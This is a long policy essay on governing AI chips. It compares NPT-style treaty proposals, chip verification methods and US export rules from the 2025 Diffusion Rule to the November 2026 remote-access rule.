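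The loss of legitimacy is harder to judge. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports that China already regards Wassenaar as hostile and humiliating, and that the arrangement has driven China's push for self-reliance in defence technology. A new group would therefore lose little Chinese goodwill, but it could do more damage among third countries, which may accept a rule against destabilising arms sales more readily than one meant to keep China behind. CSIS describes European governments as wary of controls that explicitly target China and could threaten their trade. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that the EU told Washington in late November 2026 not to impose its chip restrictions on Europe.

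The most sensible option is probably a small group for chips and chipmaking machines that works alongside Wassenaar, which would continue to maintain the general lists. The United States has begun to assemble partners in a looser arrangement that does not oblige anyone to refuse a sale. In December 2025 it announced the Pax Silica declaration on securing the supply chain for chips and AI, with founding partners that included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Ten more countries signed in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *The United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands*.

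If a new CoCom revived the old veto over members' exports, the United States could block ASML's sales and the Netherlands could block Nvidia's. US agreement to this may be as hard to obtain as Dutch agreement, because since January 2026 the United States has been willing to license some AI chips for China without asking its allies.

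## Proposals for an AI treaty on the nuclear pattern, and the objections, 2023 to 2026

A new CoCom would keep chips from a rival but offer other countries nothing. Since 2023, several writers have proposed a broader exchange modeled on the NPT, in which only countries that accept rules on AI would get chips or the use of advanced models. Most of these proposals rest on the claim that governments can control AI chips much as they control enriched uranium.

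### An inspectorate without a bargain

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under their proposal, any project above a certain level of capability or compute would have to let an international authority inspect its systems and restrict their use. A month later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea but pointed out that only member states could create such an agency.

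In their proposal, OpenAI's leaders said who would carry out inspections, but not why a government would admit the inspectors. Most governments accepted IAEA inspectors as part of the NPT's bargain or to buy a reactor. OpenAI's leaders named no members, offered members nothing in return for accepting inspections, and did not propose withholding anything from countries that stayed out.

Trager, Harack and Reuel (August 2023) added trade restrictions as an incentive. Under their plan, an international body would certify whole countries, rather than companies, as having adequate rules for civilian AI. Certified countries could refuse products made with AI in uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised hardware to them. Certification could require countries to apply both restrictions. The United States similarly restricts airlines from countries whose safety oversight falls short.

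### Chips in exchange for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name and basic bargain from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". The United States and its democratic allies would be the core members, because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states willing to follow the rules could join, though O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies such as China could.

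Members would hold the most capable AI systems on their territory to common safety standards for catastrophic risks only. In return, poorer members could choose among subsidized use of leading models, help in adapting them, reserved computing time and cash. Non-members would lose access to AI chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of risky models. Experts from a central organization would inspect members, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services to check compliance.

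O'Keefe worries that a member could collect the benefits and then leave, as North Korea left the NPT. Giving members computing time in someone else's data centre is safer than giving them chips, because a country that left would keep the chips but lose the computing time the same day. However, governments that want independence will probably find computing time less attractive.

That September, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) described an arrangement they call "NPT+" in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. A few great powers would develop the most advanced AI under agreed norms of use and stop it from spreading. Everyone else would give up developing it and share in its economic benefits, for example by using the models over the internet. Instead of inspecting one another, the great powers would track chips that cross borders, which is less intrusive than watching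 what a rival does at home, and rely on espionage for the rest.

This avoids the hardest negotiation but leaves the great powers free to race one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such a club would be enough for safety only if the temptation to take risks levels off. It did with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, another warhead added little, and they could agree on limits. But if each more powerful AI system keeps bringing an advantage that seems worth some danger, a club of two or three members could still cause a disaster.

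*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) contains the most detailed proposal for the export side. Its "Secure Chips Agreement" copies Article III of the NPT. Members would not export large quantities of leading AI chips to a country unless an International AI Agency had found that it complied with safeguards on training the largest models. Only the main producers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would need to join at first. These exporters would give up some sales, and importers would accept supervision of their training in return for chips. Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage.

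He proposes to build the agreement in stages:

- Producers and sellers give each chip a unique number and report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
- Whoever holds a chip is responsible for it until the next holder takes over, and auditors make random checks.
- Producers build features into the chips that confirm their location or limit how many of them can work together.
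- Members stop supplying countries that the agency has not approved.

The early stages would help enforce existing export controls even if governments never agreed on the final stage. The Baruch Plan had no such fallback, because nothing in it would have taken effect until everyone accepted it.

### Denying terrorists or stopping everyone

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) aim non-proliferation mainly at terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the United States and China to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might bring dominance, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. All governments have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, so the plan offers them no reward for taking part. Sellers would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data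 centres to count the chips, use tamper-evident cameras between visits, and confirm that owners had scrapped the chips they reported as obsolete.

China could share this aim more easily than it could accept staying behind. But Hendrycks and colleagues' example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that secretly sends its chips to China. A tracking system that stops such shipments would also preserve the American lead, so Beijing would have good reason to distrust it, even if its official purpose were to stop terrorists.

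Later proposals would also restrain the leading countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty under which AI safety institutes from several countries could pause large training projects that posed unacceptable risks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide limit on the computation used to train a model. An expert panel would revise the limit as methods improved. The paper cites both the NPT and Wassenaar as precedents, though Wassenaar has no inspectors and so offers little guidance on enforcing a limit.

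The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and open to all states. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the upper limit. Members could keep using existing models and would get access to computing infrastructure for permitted purposes. Non-members would face export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their AI projects. A technical body would check compliance,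 and American and Chinese intelligence agencies would make their own checks.

Under the proposed treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored building. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At half speed, 16 of them would perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 10,000 H100s could pass that limit in just over two days. Passing it would not by itself create a superintelligence, but the warning time is much shorter than the year assumed in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

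The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because they could make the limit useless. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to verify this restriction, assuming that companies may still run their existing models but may not try to improve on the best ones. Inspectors would look for forbidden research partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This is much harder than counting chips, since a small team can do useful research without a large building.

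This plan is further from the NPT than the others in one respect, because both leading countries would stop, whereas the NPT let five states keep their weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead and that the political will for this does not exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear precedent for great powers accepting comparable verified limits on developing a powerful military technology.

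### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Sastry and colleagues point out that the usual comparison of chips to uranium is inexact. Chips process data to produce a trained model, much as centrifuges process uranium to enrich it, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and the model to enriched uranium. This suggests that the best nuclear precedent for chip controls is the suppliers' list of enrichment equipment, rather than the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material.

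| | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Uranium ore is fairly common; enriching it is difficult | About one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022 |
| Producers | Four companies do most commercial enrichment | TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips |
| Detectability | Radioactive; leaves traces that inspectors can sample | Not radioactive; large data centres show up through heat and power use |
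| Civilian demand | Large for reactor fuel, very small for weapons-grade material | Very large, for the same chips that train the most dangerous models |
| Value of a fixed quantity over time | Enough for one bomb today is enough for one in 50 years | Falls behind newer chips, but can do more as algorithms improve |

The scarcity of data-centre AI chips supports the comparison with nuclear controls. These chips made up less than 1% of even high-end chips in 2022, so a rule that covered only them would not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers.

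The small number of producers also makes chips easier to control, though perhaps by less than advocates suggest. Belfield and Sastry and colleagues both observe that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while a single company dominates some steps in chipmaking. This compares fairly ordinary industrial goods with the steps in chipmaking that have the fewest suppliers. Uranium enrichment is also concentrated in a few companies, and that did not stop Pakistan from building its own plant.

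Chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. A data centre also keeps no trace of the models trained there, whereas particles on a plant's walls can reveal enrichment. The largest data centres are still hard to hide because they need so much power. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a leading training run could need five gigawatts, the output of one of the largest nuclear power plants. Smaller runs are much less visible. In 2022 researchers trained BLOOM, then one of the largest open models, using about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly what 120 American homes use.

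Civilian demand is the biggest difference between uranium and AI chips. Most reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons usually use about 90%, so a government can permit a huge civilian industry and forbid almost all of the most dangerous material. Chips have no equivalent of enrichment level. An H100 that answers customers' questions can also help train a dangerous model without any physical change. Chip controls therefore have to depend on how many chips a buyer has and what it does with them.

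Belfield considers it an advantage that chips become outdated. A country cannot rely on a stockpile for long, because it would fall behind once others bought the next generation. This helps a policy of staying ahead, but it is less reassuring if the aim is to prevent a particular dangerous capability, because better algorithms let old chips do more.

Suppose a country has 10,000 AI chips. The computation used in leading training runs has doubled about every six months. If that continued, it would grow 256-fold in four years, and the country's chips would then count for very little in a race. But a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve six times in four years. The 10,000 chips could then do what would have taken 640,000 at the start, which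 would make them capable of more harm.

Chips are thus reasonably comparable to centrifuges, but much less so to bomb material. Governments can use them to learn who is training large models and to slow some of those projects. But governments can't set a safe quantity of chips and keep it unchanged for 50 years, as the IAEA has roughly done with uranium.

### Could inspectors check an AI agreement?

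In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker was fairly optimistic about verifying an AI treaty. He argued that if governments prepared early, the foreseeable problems could become no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. Governments would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an initial inspection system whose gaps they could close quickly once they wanted a treaty. Baker did not predict that they would make these preparations.

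The researcher Yonadav Shavit has proposed a way inspectors could check how developers use their AI chips. During training, each chip regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records a short digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors later choose some chips at random and ask the developer to explain their fingerprints. They then rerun short stretches of the declared training to see whether the results match. If a tenth of the chips had been used for a secret project, a random sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99). Inspectors would still need to know where all the data centres were. In the 1980s, Iraq hid nuclear work from the IAEA by using buildings it had not declared.

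Location checks are closer to use. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within five milliseconds proves the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A server in Frankfurt would wait at least about 52 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Beijing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

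Ansari rated 20 proposed methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of chips on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings are based on published documents rather than new tests.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' usage records, measuring a site's power use, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Software that checks a chip's location, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
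| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of what a chip trained, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments approve it cryptographically |

The tools a treaty would need most are generally among the least developed. Some perform well only when everyone cooperates. For example, software has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The H100 chip can prove some facts about the software it runs, but this feature did not yet work across many chips at once, and a large training run uses thousands.

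Leading companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop a mechanism that counts operations on the chip, and it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun when Ansari published these figures in April 2026, the system would have been ready between late 2031 and early 2034. Meanwhile, China is trying to build its own chip industry, and once it succeeds, today's producers will no longer be able to decide which features the world's chips contain.

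Developers can also split training into smaller runs or spread it across several sites. One analysis found that a developer could present BLOOM's training, which took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate runs of 10²². Scher and colleagues would require no approval below that level. Small companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers spread across continents, although it is unclear whether this method can keep pace with the largest data centres.

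The checks do not have to be perfect, however. Ansari argues for chips that reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. A well-equipped government could probably defeat the protections on a few chips in a laboratory. Doing the same to thousands would be very expensive, and an inspector would have to find only some of the altered chips. This is a sensible standard for restricting the largest training runs, but it would miss smaller projects, which become more capable every year.

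### What scholars use the nuclear comparison for

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science, the research archive arXiv, and the wider web for English-language works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly used the nuclear case. She found more in the reference lists of those works. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to military AI.

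Her main finding is that most uses of the comparison do not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely. Scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and cite the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does little to support a treaty, which would need chips to be enough like nuclear goods for licences and inspections to work. Her selection may also favour the comparison, because critics who dismissed it in a few pages were less likely to qualify for inclusion.

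### The main objections

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity. Because hospitals, banks and armies use AI for different things, Horowitz and Kahn prefer rules for particular uses. The treaty proposals partly address this objection by covering only the largest training projects or the most advanced chips. O'Keefe would leave any model without dangerous capabilities to national law.

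Historians add that the line between peaceful and military nuclear technology was itself negotiated. Gabrielle Hecht has shown that governments and companies argued for decades about which materials and workplaces counted as "nuclear". For example, the standard inspection agreement under the NPT exempts uranium ore, the raw material for every uranium bomb. Diplomats also had to decide whether to treat nuclear explosions for digging canals as weapons.

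This shows that diplomats can regulate a technology that has no obvious dividing line. In the nuclear case, however, they had physical facts to work with, such as the level of enrichment. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is just as precise, but it does not match any known point at which a model becomes dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn's objection is therefore stronger against broad controls on chips than against a narrow rule on the biggest training runs.

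Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), stress that AI is largely intangible and that private companies build it, whereas governments built the first bombs. Controlling chips answers much of the objection about intangibility, but a finished model is still a file that anyone can copy. Private ownership may help enforcement, because governments often break treaties with few consequences but can fine a company, search its offices or revoke its licence. O'Keefe thinks that his framework would work best if private companies did most of the development, and would become harder to enforce if governments began building the most advanced systems themselves.

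Many critics add that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb did, and AI has had no comparable event. The Baruch Plan failed despite that shared knowledge, which partly answers the objection. The NPT succeeded only once both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so shared interest seems to have mattered more than shared fear. Washington and Beijing might come to share an interest in keeping AI from terrorists well before they agree about superintelligence.

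A more serious problem is that treaties take years to negotiate. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the START treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent talks. At the pace of recent years, the computation used in leading training runs would double 18 times in that period. The standard inspection agreement under the NPT came more than a decade after the IAEA opened. Sastry and colleagues also cite the argument that the nuclear rules grew out of a series of crises rather than foresight.

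Governments can sometimes move faster when they already know what they want. After years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the treaty banning most nuclear tests in less than two weeks in July 1963. This is a good argument for preparing drafts and testing inspection methods now. The precedent is less encouraging for the methods that Ansari rates as unready, because faster negotiation would not shorten the time needed to design new chips and replace those already in use.

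### Who would get to stay ahead?

India complained that the NPT rewarded the first states to test a bomb, and the same complaint could apply to an AI treaty that favoured the countries with the leading companies and chip factories. Belfield expects this complaint and thinks large chip buyers without strict AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent losing access. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that their plan would probably make a divided international system unavoidable.

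Unlike the NPT, Belfield's agreement has no cut-off date, so any country could adopt the required AI rules and buy chips. The rules still would not bind every country equally. If the agency found that Kenya had broken them, the producers could cut off its chip supply, but no other country could easily do the same to the United States, because American companies design most of the chips.

The compensation on offer has similar limits. Access to an American model over the internet would give a country many of AI's benefits, but the American company or government could withdraw it. The nuclear equivalent is getting electricity from someone else's reactor. Brazil and Iran, among others, wanted their own enrichment plants partly because they did not trust foreign suppliers. Off-switches in exported chips would make the dependence more obvious and would go further than the nuclear system, in which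 the IAEA cannot remotely shut down a country's reactors.

One remedy would be to require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but this idea exists only in outline so far. O'Keefe suggests letting the countries due to receive benefits help write the terms from the beginning. The London suppliers of the 1970s, by contrast, wrote rules for their customers in private.

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organization RAND, whose study Hatz reviews, compare the Baruch Plan with the NPT and conclude that a rival will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and accepted the NPT once each side was vulnerable to the other. The researchers doubt that a broad agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would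 look like.

American negotiators therefore face a dilemma. The United States has the most leverage while it is well ahead, but it can then offer little that China would consider equal. A bargain like the NPT becomes more plausible if China catches up, but by then export controls will have lost much of their power to enforce it. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring both countries to stop, which neither has agreed to do.

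China has already taken its case to the United Nations. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, which the United States and most of its allies opposed. The resolution expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes, and China has since sponsored others on the subject. In October 2023 China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". A Chinese resolution of July 2024, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, had more than 140 co-sponsors and passed without a vote. It was easier to support because it did not call on states to give up export controls.

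China's argument closely follows the developing countries' old case against the nuclear suppliers' lists. The complaint is reasonable, and many governments that buy chips share it. But China's position also depends on whether it is being restricted or is one of the suppliers. As a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it has kept India out.

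## American rules on which countries may have AI chips, 2025 to 2026

The proposals for an AI treaty were not adopted, but in January 2025 the United States issued a rule with a similar structure. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many AI chips most of them could buy. It ended soon after the administration that wrote it left office. The next administration allowed chip sales through individual deals, including with China, and in November 2026 it returned to a general rule, which also covers chips that Chinese companies rent.

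### Three tiers of buyers

The American chip rules of 2022 and 2023 required licences for exports to China and a few dozen other countries. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the requirement to the whole world but relaxed it for most buyers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says the new rule may be "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces the official reasons for it. Officials feared that advanced models would help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They also cited a law that ties national security to American technological leadership. The rule was therefore meant both to preserve a lead and to keep the technology from dangerous users, aims that do not always call for the same limits.

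The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Companies there could import AI chips in any quantity without a licence once they had certified who they were. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Officials would by default deny any application to export chips there.

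The middle tier consisted of all other countries, more than 100 in total, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), officials would presume approval until each country reached its cap and refuse applications after that.

There were several ways around the cap. Suppose three buyers wanted chips for India:

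- A university that wanted 500 H100s could import them under an exception for small orders, which did not count towards India's cap.
- An Indian cloud company could apply to become an approved operator and then build data centres up to a set size, also outside the cap.
- An American cloud company could apply for a single approval to build almost anywhere. It would have to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the top tier, at least 50% in the United States, and no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier.

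If the American company had a million chips, it could therefore put up to 70,000 in India. It could place 250,000 outside the top tier, but only by spreading them over at least four countries.

Approval came with security conditions. Operators had to meet the American government's cybersecurity standard for sensitive federal data, control who entered the building, screen their staff and report regularly on the chips they held. The reporting resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear fuel, except that companies rather than governments accepted the conditions, and they reported to an American agency.

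### What a cap meant in chips

The rule set the limits in total processing performance (TPP). A country's cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap allowed about 49,900 H100s.

| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| A middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
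| The same country after an agreement with Washington | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One approved national operator in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

A cap on total processing performance (TPP) allows fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful. For example, a country could have bought at most about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

The country cap, equivalent to 49,900 H100s, was generous for most uses of AI, such as in hospitals and banks, but too low for training a leading model. Running at half speed, that many chips could repeat the training of GPT-4 in less than ten days, and few middle-tier countries had anything like that much computing power in 2025. But the cap was only about half of the 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI had put into a single data centre in Memphis in 2024. A middle-tier country could train a leading model only if one of its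 companies won approval as an operator or an American company built the data centre.

The limit for small orders was probably the weakest part, because it applied to each buyer separately. A smuggler with 100 front companies could in principle have imported 170,000 H100s a year without a licence by having each company sign a false certificate.

### Compared with the NPT

The Diffusion Rule is the closest any government has come to a worldwide system governing access to AI, and commentators often compared its tiers to the NPT's classes of states.

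| | NPT | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | American and Soviet diplomats, with changes that other states demanded | One American agency |
| Who agreed to it | About 190 states | No other state signed anything |
| How countries were classed | By whether they had tested a nuclear device before 1967 | By an American list of allies and an American list of embargoed countries |
| What the top class owed the others | Disarmament talks and help with peaceful technology | Nothing |
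| What the others received | A right to peaceful technology, under safeguards | A quota, which Washington could change |
| Who checked | The IAEA | BIS, mostly from companies' reports |
| How it could end | A state could withdraw on three months' notice | The American government could repeal it |

A country could double its cap by reaching an agreement with the United States, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. This was the part of the rule most like a bargain, since the country would have aligned its export controls and technology policy with Washington's and received more chips in return. If dozens of countries had signed, the rule might have grown into something like the supplier agreements that Belfield and O'Keefe propose.

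The tiers were also more flexible than the NPT's classes. Washington could have moved India to the top tier with one notice. It could have moved a country down just as easily, which made the rule less reliable for buyers.

The United States wrote the Diffusion Rule alone, which avoided the years of negotiation that the NPT had required. But because no other government had agreed to the rule, none had a stake in keeping it.

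### Objections and the decision not to enforce it

The rule put ten European Union members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. On the day it was published, the European Commission said it was concerned and argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and Switzerland complained separately. A limit on Poland but not on Germany would also have been hard to enforce, because the EU has abolished border controls between them.

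*The US AI Diffusion Framework* (The Diplomat, 2025) described the rule as creating "a new, two-tiered world order" in which a few countries would dominate the rest. India had described the NPT in similar terms. The article also predicted that the rule would fail and might produce the opposite of what its drafters intended.

American companies disagreed about the rule. Nvidia called it an overreach that would squander the country's advantage, and Oracle argued that it would give most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft, which would have qualified as an approved operator, accepted the security standards but asked the government to drop the caps for countries such as Poland, India and Israel. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted a lower limit for small orders. Each position fits the company's business fairly well, since Nvidia sells chips to everyone and Anthropic competes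 with Chinese developers who want them.

The warning about Chinese competitors was weak in the short run. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. A Malaysian operator who could not get Nvidia chips would have had trouble buying many from Huawei. The political objection was stronger, because the rule was a sign to close partners such as Poland, a NATO member that buys American weapons, that Washington did not quite trust them.

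The Commerce Department announced on 12 May 2025 (the date given by Digital Policy Alert) that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, three days before companies had to comply. It objected that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status" and promised a replacement. Morrison Foerster describes the following 18 months as uncertain, because the rule remained in the regulations and had written some of BIS's earlier guidance into law. Exporters could not be sure which parts of that guidance still applied.

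### Deals instead of caps

That same week, while President Trump was travelling in the Gulf, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Even if these had been H100s, that would have been 30 times the annual rate allowed by the Diffusion Rule's country cap. The comparison exaggerates the change a little, because American companies would operate most of the chips and, as approved operators, could have installed some of them under the old rule.

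The Emirates promised in return to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to align their security rules with American ones. Licences lagged behind the announcements, but in November 2025 the Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Measured by 16-bit computing speed, that equals about 80,000 H100s, so each company was allowed more than the old cap for its whole country.

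The deals gave the United States benefits that the caps could not, including investment and a separate promise from each buyer. They also suited countries with money to invest. Kenya would have had the same cap as Saudi Arabia under the Diffusion Rule, but it had no comparable investment to offer in exchange for more chips. Because governments published few of the terms, other buyers could not tell what standard they had to meet.

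In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote AI exports. Groups of American companies would offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, servers, models, security and applications, and federal agencies would help with loans and diplomacy. Officials hoped that countries that had built their schools and ministries around American systems would not switch to Chinese ones. The programme is closer to Atoms for Peace than to the NPT because it ties the buyer to the supplier through the technology.

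### Selling chips to China

The administration then applied similar reasoning to China. In July 2025 it promised to license sales there of Nvidia's H20 chip, which it had restricted only that April. Phenomenal World (2025) points out that this was abrupt, because no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China leading American AI hardware when the government asked for advice on its AI strategy that March. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, calling the move "a strategic misstep".

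In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Lawyers doubted this was legal, because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging for licences.

The H200, which Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese customers, is a much better chip. It has the same TPP as the H100, almost seven times that of the H20, and faster memory. In January 2026 BIS moved chips of this class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The text in the Federal Register contains the conditions. Besides keeping to the cap of half of American shipments, the seller has to show that:

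- Chinese orders will not delay deliveries to customers in the United States
- factories will not divert capacity from American orders for chips of a similar or more advanced generation
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred companies cannot use the chips remotely

A laboratory in the United States also tests each shipment before export. The chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the country for testing, and a new 25% import tariff on such chips gives the government its share without a tax on exports.

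The conditions protect American supply better than they limit military use, because American officials can easily check a count of shipments but would find it much harder to establish whether a data centre near Beijing lets an army laboratory log in. The rule depends on the buyer to prevent such access.

Supporters of the sales argued that China's dependence on American chips would give the United States leverage. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". AI developers write their programs with Nvidia's software tools, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. If Chinese companies stay with Nvidia, Huawei earns less money to improve its products, and Washington could threaten to cut off the supply of Nvidia chips.

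Nuclear fuel suppliers hoped that the threat of a cut-off would restrain the buyers of their reactors, but a chip is more like the reactor than the fuel, because chips already in China would keep working for years after a cut-off. The threat affects only future purchases, and a buyer who expects a cut-off has a reason to stockpile. Rented computing time would give Washington stronger leverage.

Selling chips to make a country dependent on them also works only if that country is willing to buy them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, then discouraged companies from ordering it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that October. The Chinese government evidently understood the American argument and preferred to protect Huawei's market. Emily Harding of CSIS said in EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip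 exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026) that by November 2026 some American policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back China's industry.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing time over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer could therefore legally rent H100s in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

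The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone outside the bureau. The rule's text uses "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order.

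The rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre with large customers from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, but it does not regulate the renting itself. The threshold is a total of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824), less than half of what one buyer could have imported each year as a small order under the Diffusion Rule.

The limit is low, but a patient developer can do useful work below it. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in TPP. The same training would take about five months on 758 of these chips. Morrison Foerster notes that operators must count the chips in linked data centres together if the centres work as one, which prevents the simplest evasion. A developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies and run different experiments on each set.

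The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand later rents 2,000 H100s to a company from Shanghai, BIS treats the change as a transfer that requires a licence, even though the chips stay where they are. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Officials review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster finds some of BIS's assertions about these older arrangements contestable, understandably, since operators had relied on BIS's own advice.

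The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what a shop or a social media app shows each user. BIS considers them less dangerous, but they run on the same chips that train language models, so officials will need a way to tell what customers who rent the chips are using them for. The control also applies only to exports and to transfers abroad, so it seems not to affect a Chinese company that rents a chip in Virginia.

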